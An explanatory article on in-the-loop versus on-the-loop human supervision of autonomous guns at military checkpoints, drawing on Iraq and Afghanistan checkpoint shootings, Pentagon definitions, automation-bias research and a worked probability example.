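# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision of lethal autonomous weapons at military checkpoints

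## Checkpoints, armed machines and two ways to supervise them

A military checkpoint is a post on a road where guards stop and check people and vehicles, then let most of them through. Suppose a Marine shares a post with an armed machine, a gun on a powered mount with cameras and software that can find and track a vehicle. A car approaches, passes the warning signs and does not slow down. The driver may intend to blow up the post or may have missed the signs. Together, the Marine and the machine have a few seconds to determine whether to shoot.

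Armed forces can divide that decision in two main ways. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement, meaning one use of the weapon against one target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop.

A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. No known public record shows one firing on its own from a Marine checkpoint. The evidence comes from related settings, such as checkpoints run entirely by people, sentry guns on borders, air defence batteries and laboratory experiments. Some of these resemble a Marine checkpoint much more than others.

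### Traffic that is almost all civilian

A US Army military police lesson, *Establish Supervise A Road Block Checkpoint*, distinguishes roadblocks, which limit traffic or close a route, from checkpoints, which control movement along it. Most checkpoint work is ordinary policing. According to *MP Checkpoints*, from the same course, guards inspect cargo, check identity cards and vehicle papers, tell drivers about detours, and stop black-market goods and supplies on their way to the enemy. They post signs far enough out to give drivers time to react and keep vehicles ready to chase anyone who fails to stop. According to *This is how Marines set up vehicle checkpoints in enemy territory*, on the popular military site We Are The Mighty, Marines also use coils of concertina wire to form a winding lane that slows cars, and the wire soon wraps around the wheels of any car that drives over it.

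The standard response to a driver who runs the checkpoint and keeps going is to chase them. Shooting to kill becomes an option when the guard judges that the driver shows hostile intent, which means the threat of an imminent attack. Under US rules, hostile intent can justify firing in self-defence. If time allows, the guard first gives a graded series of warnings, which the military calls escalation of force.

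On a conventional battlefield, a soldier can often identify enemies by their uniforms, weapons and positions. At a checkpoint, nearly everyone who arrives is a civilian with an everyday reason to be on that road, and an attacker tries to look like one. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding the intentions behind a person's actions, and that a robot could not do this. That was a judgement about machines in 2012, and software has improved a great deal since. Attackers are also rare, which is a second difficulty that better software does not remove.

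At a hypothetical checkpoint, one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and the machine flags 99 percent of the cars with bombs and 1 percent of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 cars, it raises about 101 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Even with a tenth of that false alarm rate, it would flag about ten harmless cars for every bomb, and somebody would have to catch those mistakes before the gun fired.

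### The steps of an engagement

An engagement at the post begins with the first sight of the car and ends with a shot or a decision to hold fire. The table shows who would take each step.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the car | Machine or Marine | Machine or Marine | Machine |
| Track it | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify it as a threat or harmless | Machine proposes, Marine judges | Machine; Marine checks if time allows | Machine |
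| Warn the driver | Marine or machine | Marine or machine | Machine |
| Decide to engage | Marine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Machine, once the Marine approves | Machine, unless the Marine stops it | Machine |
| Stop | Marine refuses, or cancels before the shot | Marine vetoes before the shot | Nobody can |
| If the Marine does nothing | The gun does not fire | The gun fires | The gun fires |

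Designers can assign the early steps fairly freely. The machine can do all the detecting and tracking under any of the three arrangements, and either the Marine or the machine can give the warning. The main difference is in the last row. If the Marine is looking the other way or cannot decide, the gun fires with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. Hesitation therefore puts the Marines at risk in the loop if the car is a bomb, and the driver at risk on the loop if it is not.

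Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks the second risk disqualifies the arrangement. Under a veto, the attack goes ahead unless a human intervenes. Sharkey (2018) wrote in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that this undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. The argument for accepting it is speed. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who headed North American air defence in 2020, telling a Senate committee that the military had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide at "the speed of relevance". His command watches for missiles and hostile aircraft, though, and unlike a missile, a car at a checkpoint usually has an innocent reason to be there.

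The value of the Marine's supervision on the loop depends on the veto window, the time between when the machine announces a target and when it fires. In that time the Marine has to notice the announcement, find the car, assess it and press the switch. If the window is too short, the Marine is nominally supervising the weapon but can't stop it from firing. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon with very limited supervision, whatever its maker calls it, as effectively out of the loop.

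In-the-loop approval also has a timing problem. Suppose the Marine approves the shot when the car is 150 metres away and the gun fires two seconds later. The driver may brake in between. During those two seconds the Marine is effectively on the loop, because the gun will fire unless the Marine intervenes.

### Choosing a target or approving the machine's choice

"In the loop" covers jobs that feel very different to the person doing them. Sharkey sorts human control of weapons into five levels:

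1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

At levels 1 to 3, the human is in the loop. At level 2 the Marine might see four marked vehicles on a screen and pick one of them, or none. At level 3 a box appears around a single car, with a button beside it. Sharkey would accept level 2 if the operator has time to weigh each target, though he warns that people tend to favour the top entry in a ranked list. He rejects level 3 because people come to trust the machine's answer and stop looking for reasons against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded the scale slightly. Their fourth level mentions only a human who supervises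 and can override and abort. It specifies no time limit, so "on the loop" can mean that the operator has half a minute of warning or only half a second.

Sharkey's ideal includes full awareness of the surroundings and enough time to deliberate. A guard with only a rifle would often fall short of it too, since a speeding car leaves no time to deliberate. At a checkpoint, it is therefore fairer to compare a supervised weapon with that guard than with the ideal.

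People other than campaigners share his worry about approval at the press of a button. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the US delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons, which told other governments that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to carry out human judgment. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives an example from air defence. The Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target. A former operator described the human part as pressing a button to authorise the rest, close to the limit of how fast people can react. DiNapoli concludes that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement.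 It requires only that an operator approve before the gun fires, however little thought goes into the approval.

### Where the terms come from and how the Pentagon's differ

The phrase "human in the loop" predates autonomous weapons. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers on weapons now repeat the definitions in *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It describes in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only with a human command, on-the-loop weapons as robots that do so under the oversight of a human who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that need no human input. The report presented this division as already in common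 use.

Two days later the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, with different names for much the same things. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched them up: "semi-autonomous" for in the loop, "human-supervised autonomous" for on the loop and "autonomous" for out of the loop. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite in June 2026, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported. It defines three categories:

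- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the target is a car with people in it, that probably means before the first round.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

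The directive's glossary classifies supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so a checkpoint gun that fires unless the Marine stops it is an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, instead equates the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop" and separates supervised weapons from it.

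"Semi-autonomous" is also a broader category than it sounds. The U.S. Department of Defense allows such a weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A Marine who picks a car from a list and a Marine who approves the machine's pick would both seem to have selected the target. So would a Marine who approves a particular convoy once and leaves the gun to engage each vehicle in it without further approval. A general class of targets, unlike a particular convoy, does not count as a specific group. "Every car that passes the second sign" looks like a class, so a gun acting on that instruction would be autonomous even if a Marine had typed it in that morning.

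The loop terms and the Pentagon's categories therefore match only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* illustrates this with the Altius, a drone that the US arms maker Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop" because it can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The same machine can work either way, depending on a setting or a standing order.

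DiNapoli would drop the idea of the loop altogether. He argues that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which decisions the loop includes. If it covers the Marine's whole watch, including the decision to switch the gun on, the Marine is in the loop even if the gun then picks its own targets. If it covers only a single shot, the same Marine is on the loop at best. DiNapoli's objection is strong for aircraft that fly long missions with many layers of decisions. A checkpoint is simpler because the decision whether to shoot is made separately for each approaching car, so it is natural to define the loop around a single engagement.

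Pentagon practice may be shifting towards supervision. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that AI would start some steps of the targeting process under human supervision, according to a doctrine approved in April 2026. Under existing procedure, a person starts each step. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

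### How a supervisor stops checking

Both arrangements rely on a Marine who looks at the car as well as the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They named two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the machine advised it. For example, the gun's software marks a taxi as a threat and the Marine approves the shot, though a look through binoculars would have shown children in the back seat. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the software leaves a van unmarked, and the Marine waves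 it up to the barrier without noticing how low it sits on its springs.

A failed veto has features of both an error of omission and an error of commission. The machine signals that the taxi is its target, and the Marine trusts it and lets it fire. The Marine has done nothing, as in an error of omission, but the mistake was believing the machine's signal. That makes the case closer to an error of commission, except that a Marine on the loop can commit this error without acting.

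Sharkey explains the bias through the psychologist's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt and fits fragments of information into a story, as when an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and takes the tools for rifles. Stress and hurry disrupt the slower thinking that might correct the story. At a checkpoint, a marked car that fails to brake supplies two such fragments. If the machine classifies cars more accurately than the Marine does, following it will spare some drivers and some guards. The bias does harm when the machine is wrong and the Marine had the means to see the error. Since Sharkey wrote, experimenters have tried to measure the bias in decisions about force.

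*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring how prone people are to complacency, defines it as monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than the job requires, and performing worse as a result. A Marine who has watched the gun classify cars correctly for three weeks may glance at the screen every few minutes instead of at every car, and so miss the moment when the gun marks an ambulance as a target. The paper also counts delayed responses as failures. A late response from a human in the loop delays the shot, but one from a human on the loop may come after it.

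People also get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and this has little to do with trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on the supervision of automated systems, treats this decline separately from complacency. In the fifth hour of a night watch, a Marine who distrusts the gun can still miss a car pulling out of the queue, and so can a Marine with no gun to supervise. More frequent reliefs would probably help with this decline, but they would do less for a Marine who has stopped checking because the gun has always been right.

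## Checkpoints run by people alone: Iraq and Afghanistan

American guards in Iraq and Afghanistan had no software to advise them when they decided whether to shoot, so their record is the standard for judging an armed machine. The record is an imperfect match for a Marine checkpoint because many of the detailed cases come from the Army, and the casualty counts combine checkpoint shootings with shootings from moving convoys.

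### Reading an approaching car

The US Army set out its escalation-of-force steps in a Traffic Control Operations Handbook of April 2006. Together with the signs and obstacles that come before them, the steps in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) run as follows:

1. Signs and obstacles tell drivers to slow down.
2. If a car keeps coming, the guard signals with horns, lights, flares or flash-bang devices.
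3. The guard fires warning shots into the air or near the car.
4. The guard fires disabling shots at the tyres and engine.
5. As a last resort, the guard fires at the driver.

Soldiers tied each step to a car's distance from the checkpoint. The US 3rd Infantry Division's procedure called for an alert line and a warning line on the approach, according to a 2005 Army investigation reposted by an Italian blog, Grillotalpa (2005). At one post, soldiers shone lights on a car by the time it reached the alert line and fired warning shots if it reached the warning line.

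Each step also helps the guard judge the driver's intent. A driver who brakes at the light is probably harmless. If the car keeps coming after the light and the warning shots, there are fewer innocent explanations and the guard has less time to consider them. This works only if the driver notices the signal, understands it and can stop. In September 2008, an elderly man in Ninewah province drove his pickup towards a US convoy while the soldiers shouted, waved and showed their weapons. He had cataracts and apparently could not see them. When they fired warning shots he tried to stop, but his brakes were poor, and the soldiers shot him dead.

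Shots meant to disable a car can also kill the people inside. In Ramadi on 14 June 2005, an Opel ignored Marines' hand signals, and they fired at its front grille from about 100 metres away. The car kept coming at 40 to 45 mph, so they fired at the driver, and it stopped directly in front of their orange cones. Seven of the eleven civilians inside died, including two children. According to the military log, the family had put their children on the floor, and the shots at the grille had probably passed through the car at that height. Of the incidents described here, this one is the most similar to a shooting at a Marine checkpoint.

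Speed, distance and a missed signal are only indirect evidence of what a driver intends. The researcher Thomas Gregory studied 154 declassified incident reports from Iraq. *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, Peace Science Digest's summary of his 2019 article, lists driving too fast near a checkpoint and swaying into the wrong lane among the behaviours that soldiers took for a threat. Gregory argues that feelings and racial assumptions shaped these decisions alongside the formal rules. Soldiers usually write such reports after the event and have reason to justify themselves, so the reports are better evidence of what counted as an acceptable reason to fire than of what a guard felt at the time.

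The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) criticises the rule on hostile intent as excessively subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad. Two guards could watch the same car, reach opposite decisions and both be following the rule. An armed machine would need something more definite, so somebody would have to translate "hostile intent" into speeds, distances and patterns of movement, as alert and warning lines already do in part.

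### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

Two governments investigated one shooting in enough detail to reconstruct it almost second by second. On the evening of 4 March 2005, seven US Army National Guard soldiers with two Humvees were blocking a ramp onto the Baghdad airport road, with orders to turn every car back. Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, was heading for the airport with Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just secured. His colleague Andrea Carpani was driving.

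The soldiers had expected to hold the ramp for about 15 minutes while the US ambassador's convoy passed. The convoy reached its base at 8.10 pm, but the soldiers did not learn this because of communications problems, and they were still there at 8.50. They had turned back 15 to 30 cars. They had also received radio warnings of two possible car bombs, one in a black car and one in a white car. The gunner in the nearer Humvee had to operate both a hand-held spotlight and a machine gun.

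The US Army's findings, reproduced in Grillotalpa's *Verbale Calipari* (2005), give this sequence:

| Car's distance from the gunner's Humvee | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 140 metres | The gunner saw the car and then turned the spotlight on it |
| 119 metres, the alert line | A second soldier aimed a green laser at the windscreen; the car did not slow, and the gunner shouted |
| 83 metres, the warning line | The gunner fired two to four rounds into the grass beside the road, still holding the spotlight |
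| Just past the warning line | He dropped the spotlight, swung the gun across and fired at the front of the car |
| 38 metres | The car stopped |

Eleven rounds hit the car. Calipari died a few minutes later, and Sgrena was wounded. The shooting lasted about four seconds, and the car stopped at most seven seconds after it crossed the alert line.

The Italian investigators worked alongside the Americans but wrote their own report. The two governments agreed that nobody had killed Calipari deliberately, that the soldiers were tired, and that all the bullets that hit the car came from one firing point. Arie, in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, compared the two accounts for the Christian Science Monitor. The main disagreements were these:

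| Point | US investigators | Italian investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 50 mph at the warning line | The car had slowed from about 43 mph well before the ramp |
| Warnings | Light, laser, shouts and warning shots came before the disabling shots | Light and gunfire came only seconds apart |
| The roadblock | The soldiers had positioned it properly, though without warning signs | It lacked the most elementary precautions |
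| The soldiers | They knew the rules and followed them | Stress and probably inexperience made some of them react instinctively |
| Prior notice | Coordination with US forces might have prevented the death | Drivers had no duty to announce themselves before the curfew |

The two accounts give similar warning times. At 50 mph, a car travels from the 140-metre point to the warning line in about two and a half seconds, so by the US figures the driver had at most that long between the first light and the first shots. NZ Herald's *Italy hits back at US report on death* relayed Italian media reports that the warning lasted three seconds, which was too short for the car to stop.

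The US finding on speed also fits poorly with the Army's own measurements. The car stopped about 45 metres past the warning line, so at 50 mph on a wet road Carpani would have had to brake hard almost from the line itself. Yet the investigators found that he did not brake until bullets were hitting the car, after the gunner had fired the warning burst, dropped the light and swung the gun across. Perhaps the car was going more slowly, or Carpani braked earlier. The distances may also be wrong, because soldiers moved the vehicles soon after the shooting and the investigators had to work out their positions from photographs and witness statements. Both governments accepted that moving the vehicles had made it impossible to establish the speed forensically.

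Even if the US figure of 50 mph is right, that speed was not unusual at that spot. Three weeks later, a radar operator measured two samples of traffic in dry weather. Cars crossed the alert line at average speeds of 44 and 46 mph, then slowed to about 25 mph for the curve. If the soldiers were right, the Italians' car differed from this traffic mainly in that it did not slow down.

Carpani's own account raises difficulties too. An American sergeant who spoke to him in Spanish that night reported that Carpani told him he had heard shots, panicked and sped up. The Italians suggested that the sergeant had misunderstood. In later testimony reported by l'Unità (2011), Carpani said that he braked and stopped as soon as he saw the spotlight, and that the shooting began only then. He also thought he had heard two weapons of different calibres, but the US investigators found that only one soldier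 had fired.

Whichever account is right, drivers approaching the post had too little warning. The warning signs were in storage. The US investigators recommended more signs, speed bumps, spike strips and sirens, and reviewing the practice of having one soldier operate both the spotlight and the gun. A machine could have operated the spotlight, or measured the car's speed, without taking any part in the decision to fire.

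### Counting the dead

The largest count comes from the Iraq War Logs, US military reports that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched them by hand and found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys from 2004 to 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people died. The dead included 681 civilians, at least 30 of them children, and 120 insurgents. The others were Iraqi soldiers and police. Channel 4 (2010), covering the same analysis, reported 834 deaths.

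In these incidents, guards and convoy crews therefore killed nearly six civilians for every insurgent. The ratio does not measure how often guards misjudged a car, because it leaves out the thousands of incidents in which nobody died. It may also leave out bombers who reached their targets, because the logs have separate categories for explosions and enemy attacks.

The logs have gaps and errors. Soldiers involved in the incidents wrote many of the entries soon afterwards. The collection has no top-secret reports and omits many well-known events, according to EBSCO's *WikiLeaks Iraq War Documents*. Some entries are false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Five bombshells from WikiLeaks Iraq war documents* notes that one attributes the deaths of 15 civilians in Haditha to a bomb, although American troops had shot them. Official findings that a shooting was lawful need similar care. In an Army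 file among the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, an investigating officer ruled that a shooting had complied with the rules of engagement, although nobody had taken statements from Iraqi witnesses. A handwritten note on the same page reads "Proper escalation of force not used."

Summaries of Gregory's article disagree about what another figure measures. Peace Science Digest reports that one Iraqi civilian was killed at a coalition checkpoint each day in 2006 and 2007, while Inkstick reports one a day "killed or injured". Inkstick's version fits the logs much better, because one death a day would come to about 730 in two years, more deaths than the Bureau found in six years.

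The numbers for Afghanistan are smaller. US and NATO troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in 95 convoy and checkpoint shootings between June 2009 and March 2010, according to military statistics cited in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010). These figures exclude shootings by private security guards protecting convoys. The United Nations, which also included shootings by Afghan forces, counted 41 civilian deaths in 2008 and 36 in 2009.

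General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, discussed these shootings with his troops in early 2010. "We've shot an amazing number of people," he said, and to his knowledge "none has proven to have been a real threat to the force". He said that in the nine months or so since he had taken command, no escalation-of-force incident in which troops had hurt someone had turned out to involve a vehicle carrying a suicide bomb or weapons, and many of the vehicles had carried families. He added that he was not criticising the guards, who had to make very fast decisions in unclear situations. Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* published the full exchange.

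His remark shows that a driver's failure to obey a signal was weak evidence of the driver's intentions in Afghanistan at that time. Car bombers were still a real threat. Guards in Iraq did kill insurgents in such incidents, and the cases he was describing would not have included an attack that succeeded.

### What better procedures achieved

After the fall of Baghdad in 2003, US commanders told Human Rights Watch that they had found many faults in their checkpoint procedures and were correcting them. Two years later, after Calipari's death, Human Rights Watch (2005) found that US forces were still not taking basic precautions.

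In the 2006 handbook, General David Petraeus told leaders to "shape situations to minimise the tough calls" that guards had to make. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that death rates then fell. Its figures imply about 13 civilian deaths a month from January 2004 to April 2006, and about seven a month from then to the end of 2009.

The handbook probably explains only part of the fall in deaths. Civilian deaths in these incidents had risen from 22 in 2004 to nearly 300 in 2005, or almost 25 a month. Subtracting both years from the total up to April 2006 leaves roughly 40 to 50 deaths for the first four months of 2006, so the monthly rate had already halved by the time the handbook came out. Units may have adopted its methods earlier, or Iraqi drivers may have learned how to approach American troops. The number of checkpoints and the level of violence also changed, and the logs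 don't show how much each cause contributed.

In Afghanistan, McChrystal tightened the rules on force and urged "courageous restraint". Civilian deaths caused by US, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 percent in 2009, and deaths from air strikes fell the most. Oppel reported no such improvement in checkpoint and convoy shootings. This may be because several people can often refuse an air strike before it happens, while one frightened guard at a checkpoint has to apply a new directive in a few seconds.

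A soldier asked McChrystal whether troops could explain to local people which behaviour they found threatening and how they would react to it. McChrystal thought it was a great idea but did not know whether anyone had tried it. He said drivers might not have known what the troops expected of them and might have panicked at a warning shot.

### Whether a machine could afford to wait

Fear gives a guard a reason to fire early. According to the Italian report that Arie quotes, the soldier who shot at Calipari's car felt threatened and was thinking of his young daughters while he counted the seconds and tried to calculate the car's speed. A radar would have measured the speed at once. An armed machine has no life to lose, so its owners could let a car come closer before it fired and accept losing the machine if the car blew up. A little more time might have saved the old man in Ninewah, who was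 already trying to stop. It would have saved Calipari if Carpani's later testimony is accurate.

In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, makes the related argument that ambiguous situations and short reaction times make failures of human judgement more likely, and that autonomous weapons could improve both self-defence and compliance with the laws of war. In her opening scenario, however, a fictional destroyer sinks because its defences need an operator's permission to fire while supersonic missiles are closing in. This supports using fast machines against missiles, but has little bearing on how long to wait before firing at an approaching car.

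How long a checkpoint can safely wait before firing depends on where its people are. Two of the soldiers at the Baghdad ramp were standing outside their vehicles, and waiting longer would have risked their lives if the car had carried a bomb. A Marine sharing a post with the machine would face the same risk. The argument that the machine can wait longer is stronger if the Marines are behind blast walls or some distance away. But a Marine firing a remote-controlled gun from the same shelter would also have less to fear and could wait just as long. The benefit then comes from moving people out of danger, which is also possible with a human in the loop.

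A person sets the distance or confidence level at which a machine fires, and a commander worried about car bombs could set it to shoot as early as a nervous guard would. The setting would at least be the same for every car, and others could inspect it before anyone died.

The opposing argument, which Human Rights Watch made against autonomous weapons in 2012, is that recognising a confused driver takes human understanding. In the Iraqi cases, a guard would have needed to imagine, as a person can, missing a hand signal or not expecting a roadblock on a road that was open the day before. Calipari's car had its interior light on, which a guard with more time might have thought odd for a bomber. A machine that treated speed and failure to stop as sufficient evidence would have fired on many of the same people the guards did.

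Those guards were human, though, and many of them still misread the driver. At night, with a car more than 80 metres away and closing, they had little to judge the driver by. Gregory's findings suggest that prejudice also affected their judgement. McChrystal and the soldier who questioned him had time to think when they considered how a checkpoint looks to a driver. Whoever planned the Baghdad roadblock could have considered this too, and put a warning sign on the ramp before the first car arrived.

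## One approaching car under both kinds of supervision

This constructed example keeps the gun, the Marine and the traffic the same and changes only the kind of supervision. The numbers are illustrative round figures, not checkpoint measurements, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### How many seconds the Marine gets

The machine first detects a car at 150 metres, and the gun has to stop it before it comes within 30 metres of the post. At a steady speed, the car covers those 120 metres in 8.6 seconds at 50 km/h or 5.4 seconds at 80 km/h. The machine takes 1 second to classify the car, and warning the driver takes another 3 seconds, slightly longer than Calipari's driver had by the US figures. That leaves the Marine 4.6 seconds at 50 km/h or 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h.

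| Seconds | Steady 50 km/h | Steady 80 km/h | 50 km/h, then accelerating hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 m to 30 m | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Machine classifies the car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning to the driver | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for the Marine | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The driver in the last column starts accelerating at 150 metres and is doing about 114 km/h by the 30-metre point. The acceleration, 3.4 metres per second squared, is the value engineers should assume for an attacker's car under the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-022-01* (2017), a design standard for the gates of US bases.

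That standard deals with a similar problem, how far behind the guards to place a barrier so that they can raise it before a car that runs the gate gets there. It requires engineers to allow at least 3 seconds for the guard to react, 4 for signals that warn other drivers and 2 for the barrier to rise. The 9-second total is more than even the slower car allows. A car that accelerates away from the identity check from 25 mph covers about 240 metres in that time, twice the distance in the example. Engineers can design a permanent gate to meet this requirement, but Marines setting up a post on an existing road may have to accept a shorter approach.

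If the car approaches at 80 km/h, the Marine has less than half of the 3 seconds that the standard allows for a guard to react. The standard accepts 1 second only if the guards already know which car to watch and have had time to prepare. An armed machine could help by pointing out the car early. But the standard's times are for a guard pressing a button to raise a barrier, and deciding whether to kill a driver should take longer.

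A Department of Defense standard, still listed as active, also forbids sensors to raise these barriers by themselves, because false alarms are possible and a barrier that rises in an emergency is dangerous. Radar and cameras may alert the guards to a speeding car, but a guard has to press the button. In effect, the standard requires a human in the loop for a barrier at a base gate. It does not cover guns, but a gun that fired on the same false alarm would probably do more harm than a barrier.

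*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends in-the-loop control for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A checkpoint presents a separate decision for each car but allows only seconds to make it. Time is also a problem for on-the-loop control, because the operator has only 1.4 seconds to veto. Firlej and Taeihagh want guidelines on when an operator can override a weapon's choice.

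The Marine can study the car while the machine warns the driver, which raises the time for looking to 7.6 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.4 seconds at 80 km/h. The driver's response to the warning may be the best evidence available, but it still comes late. The calculation also assumes that the car stops the moment the gun fires, which the Opel in Ramadi did not, and this assumption makes the available time look longer.

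### How often a flag is right

The traffic and the machine are the same as in the earlier example, with one attacker in 10,000 cars, a detection rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model a weapon that flags targets for an operator, and they use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a flagged object is to be a real target:

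P(attacker, given a flag) = (share of attackers × detection rate) ÷ (share of attackers × detection rate + share of harmless cars × false alarm rate)

For the checkpoint this gives:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098

About 1 in 100 flagged cars is therefore an attacker, compared with about 1 in 990,000 unflagged cars. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use "compliance" for responding to an alarm and "reliance" for trusting the machine when it is silent. At this checkpoint, relying on the machine's silence would be sensible, but complying with its alarms would nearly always be a mistake. A Marine who has heard that the machine is 99 percent accurate could easily think that a flagged car has a 99 percent chance of being a bomb.

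### The same Marine under each default

After the machine flags a car, the Marine has to notice the alert, judge the car and act in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, similarly separates detecting a cue from interpreting it, because different things go wrong at each stage. A badly designed screen or a very brief display can stop people from noticing a cue, while how they interpret it depends partly on their prior beliefs and how serious they think a mistake would be. Acting in time is a separate step here because the car keeps moving.

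Suppose the Marine notices 80 percent of alerts, correctly judges 90 percent of flagged cars, whether or not they are harmless, and acts in time in 70 percent of cases.

With the Marine in the loop, the gun fires on a flagged harmless car only if the Marine notices the alert, misjudges the car and approves the shot in time. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056, or about 6 of the 100 harmless cars. The gun fires on a flagged attacker only if the Marine notices the alert, judges the car correctly and approves the shot in time. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

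With the Marine on the loop, the gun fires on a flagged car unless the Marine notices, judges the car harmless and vetoes in time. For a harmless car, the chance of all three is again 50.4 percent, so the gun fires on the other 49.6 percent, or about 50 cars. For an attacker, whom the Marine would have to misjudge, the chance is 5.6 percent, so the gun fires on 94.4 percent of flagged attackers.

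| | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cars the gun fires on, out of 100 flagged | 6 | 50 |
| Chance that the gun engages a flagged attacker | 50% | 94% |

In both rows, the two kinds of supervision differ by 44 percentage points. The Marine notices the alert and acts in time in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of cases. In those cases, the Marine's judgement determines whether the weapon fires, so the kind of supervision makes no difference. In the other 44 percent, the system's default determines the outcome. Training the Marine to judge cars better would reduce wrongful shootings under both kinds of supervision but would not narrow the gap between them.

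Switching from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision therefore causes 44 more wrongful shootings for every 10,000 cars and raises the chance of stopping the one attacker among them by about 44 percentage points. For each additional attacker stopped, the gun would fire on about 100 more harmless cars. This ratio depends only on the mix of cars that the machine flags, not on how alert or skilled the Marine is. If each wrongful shooting killed one person, the switch would save lives only if the bomb would have killed more than about 100 people.

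The ratio would be very different for an air defence battery. If half the objects its radar flagged were real missiles, the battery would fire one wrongful shot for each extra missile it intercepted. A checkpoint could approach that ratio only if attackers were far more common or false alarms far rarer.

In-the-loop control also has serious weaknesses in this example. Half of the flagged attackers get past the 30-metre point unless something else stops them. Most shots also still hit the wrong people. Attackers are so rare that even when the machine flags a car and the Marine judges it to be a threat, it is an attacker only about 1 time in 12.

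### Adding automation bias

Suppose the Marine trusts the machine too much and correctly judges only 50 percent of the harmless cars the machine flags. Everything else stays the same, including the Marine's judgement of attackers. In the loop, the chance of a wrongful shooting rises to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. On the loop, the chance of a correct veto falls to 0.28, so the chance of a wrongful shooting rises to 0.72.

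| Harmless cars the gun fires on, out of 100 flagged | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Without automation bias | 6 | 50 |
| With automation bias | 28 | 72 |

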